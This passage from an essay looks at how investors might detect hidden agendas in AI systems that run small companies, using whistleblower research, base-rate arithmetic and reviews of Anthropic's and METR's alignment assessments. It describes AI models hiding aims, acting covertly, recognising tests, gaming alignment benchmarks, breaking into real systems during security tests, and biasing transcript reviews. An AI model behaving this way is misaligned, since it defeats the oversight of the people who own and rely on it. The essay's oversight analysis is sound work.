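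Flags can also show which companies are worth a more expensive check. If a close examination costs $20,000 per company, examining all 280 would cost $5.6 million, while examining the 15.5 flagged companies in the table would cost $310,000. If the examination detects half of the hidden agendas and wrongly accuses 5% of the other companies, a company that fails both checks has a 57% chance of having a hidden agenda, which is high enough to justify even the $10 million replacement. But the two checks together catch only 0.9 of the original six hidden agendas.

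The 57% figure is based on the assumption that errors in the two checks are unrelated. But a company that relies heavily on its AI may have a founder who can't explain a decision, a computing bill that nobody understands and good reasons not to switch systems. All three are signs that the AI does most of the work, so an investor who treats them as separate warnings is counting one fact three times.

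### Who usually exposes fraud

Someone has to notice a sign of a hidden agenda and tell the investors. Research on fraud suggests that this is often someone who wasn't hired to look. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read each case's history to identify who had exposed it, and found that no type of person or organisation accounted for more than 20% of the cases.

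An earlier working paper with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), gives figures for several groups:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened corporate auditing, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases. Afterwards they discovered slightly more than half.

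Employees know a lot about their company, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) find that access to information makes people significantly more likely to become whistleblowers. The study also finds that employees tend to end up worse off for speaking up, except where they can bring a *qui tam* suit, in which someone who reports fraud against the government receives a share of the money recovered. Evidence from healthcare, where such suits are common, suggests that rewards can encourage whistleblowers without producing too many frivolous claims.

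An AI-run business has few employees who could notice a problem and report it. Suppose something is wrong at a company, and each employee has a 2% chance each year of noticing it and telling an outsider. With thirty employees, the chance that at least one does so is 45% a year, and with four it is 8%. Real employees talk to each other, so their chances aren't independent, but the difference would still be large.

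The loss goes beyond the employees' own 19%, because journalists and regulators often depend on insiders for information. Crypto AG's secret leaked partly through former employees. At the dental company, the people who knew most might be a part-time bookkeeper and a contractor who fixes the office network.

Even thirty employees might not know of an AI's hidden agenda, because an AI that is waiting to act on it doesn't need their help. The cases in the study, by contrast, were frauds, which usually need people to falsify records or keep quiet while others do.

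People outside the company could partly replace the missing employees as witnesses. Dentists notice when software changes in ways that don't help them, and suppliers know what they are selling. Cloud providers see how much computing a customer uses, though they have little reason to complain about a customer that pays its bills. Other AI agents might also speak up, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in Lynch and colleagues' experiment. A company that used one developer's AI for operations and another's for its accounts would have at least two systems that might contradict each other.

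Rewards for exposing a hidden agenda would be cheap to offer in such a small company. Under American law, some whistleblowers already receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large securities cases, but a bookkeeper who only suspects that the AI is pursuing the wrong goal has no violation to report. A venture fund could offer $100,000 for evidence that the AI was using the company for a purpose the board hadn't approved. It could extend the offer to contractors and suppliers at no extra cost unless one of them claimed the reward.

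### Examining the AI itself

Bills, contracts and whistleblower reports are indirect evidence, so investors might prefer to have experts examine the AI itself. Experts can test an AI in ways they can't test a human founder. They could run a thousand copies, tell some that the funding round has closed and others that they will be replaced on Monday, and compare what they do. If the developer cooperated, they could also study the computations inside the model.

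Developers already examine their own models, with far better access than any investor would get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. For severe misalignment that depends on the context, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. This weaker claim would cover an aim that appeared only when a model was running a company.

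The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Either would make it easier for a model with a hidden agenda to pass.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's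 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For an investor, METR's agreement matters less than its reason, which is that capabilities are limited. Limited capabilities are reassuring about a catastrophe this year, but they don't show that a model shares its owners' aims. The dental company's AI only has to run a software business and hide an aim, which takes much less ability than causing a catastrophe. If its capabilities improve, the reassurance weakens just as the company becomes more attractive to investors.

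Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, though it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A deeper examination might find more, but the evidence can be hard to interpret and to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

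Even a developer can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

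Two lessons from this would also apply to investors. An outside examination can help simply because the company has to gather its records. And nobody can read 9.2 million transcripts, so an AI will do much of the reading, and it may have preferences about the result.

Even with better access, investigators would lack an agreed method. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved its aims or just taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra, who works on outside investigations of this kind, wants investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

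An examination could therefore change the odds of a hidden agenda without proving whether there is one. If experts cleared 95% of the AIs with no hidden agenda and 80% of those with one, then among the 280 funded companies, the chance that a cleared company has a hidden agenda would be 1.8%, compared with 2.1% before. If they cleared only 10% of the AIs with a hidden agenda, the chance would fall to 0.2%. Nobody knows whether the real rate is closer to 80% or 10%, because nobody has a group of AIs with real long-term agendas to test the methods on. Researchers can train a model to have a secret aim and see whether others find it, but a deliberately planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

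Examining an AI model has a great economic advantage over examining a company because many companies use the same model. If a thorough examination costs $5 million, no fund would pay for it before making a $10 million investment. But spread across 10,000 companies that use the model, the cost is $500 each, so the developer, a regulator or a group of large customers could reasonably pay for it.

A shared examination would cover the aims training gave the model, but not what the dental company has added since, including its own instructions, connected tools and three years of notes the AI has written for itself. Somebody would still have to check these additions at each company, and the usual investment contract lets the company withhold them as trade secrets.
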